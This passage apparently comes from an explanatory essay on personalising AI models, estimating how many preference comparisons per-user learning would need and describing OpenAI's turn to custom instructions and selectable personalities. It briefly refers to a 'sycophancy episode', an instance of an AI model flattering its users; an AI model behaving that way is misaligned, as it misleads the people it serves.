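Learning each user's preferences separately would take the most comparisons. Twenty from each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would total 10 billion, about 7,000 times Meta's total for Llama 2. Developers would not have to pay for these comparisons, but few users would want to make them. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit everyone. It pointed to custom instructions, in which users describe the behaviour they want, and said it was building several default personalities for users to choose from. With either option, a user can convey in a sentence or one selection what might otherwise take many comparisons. The agenda proposed feedback in natural language for a similar reason.
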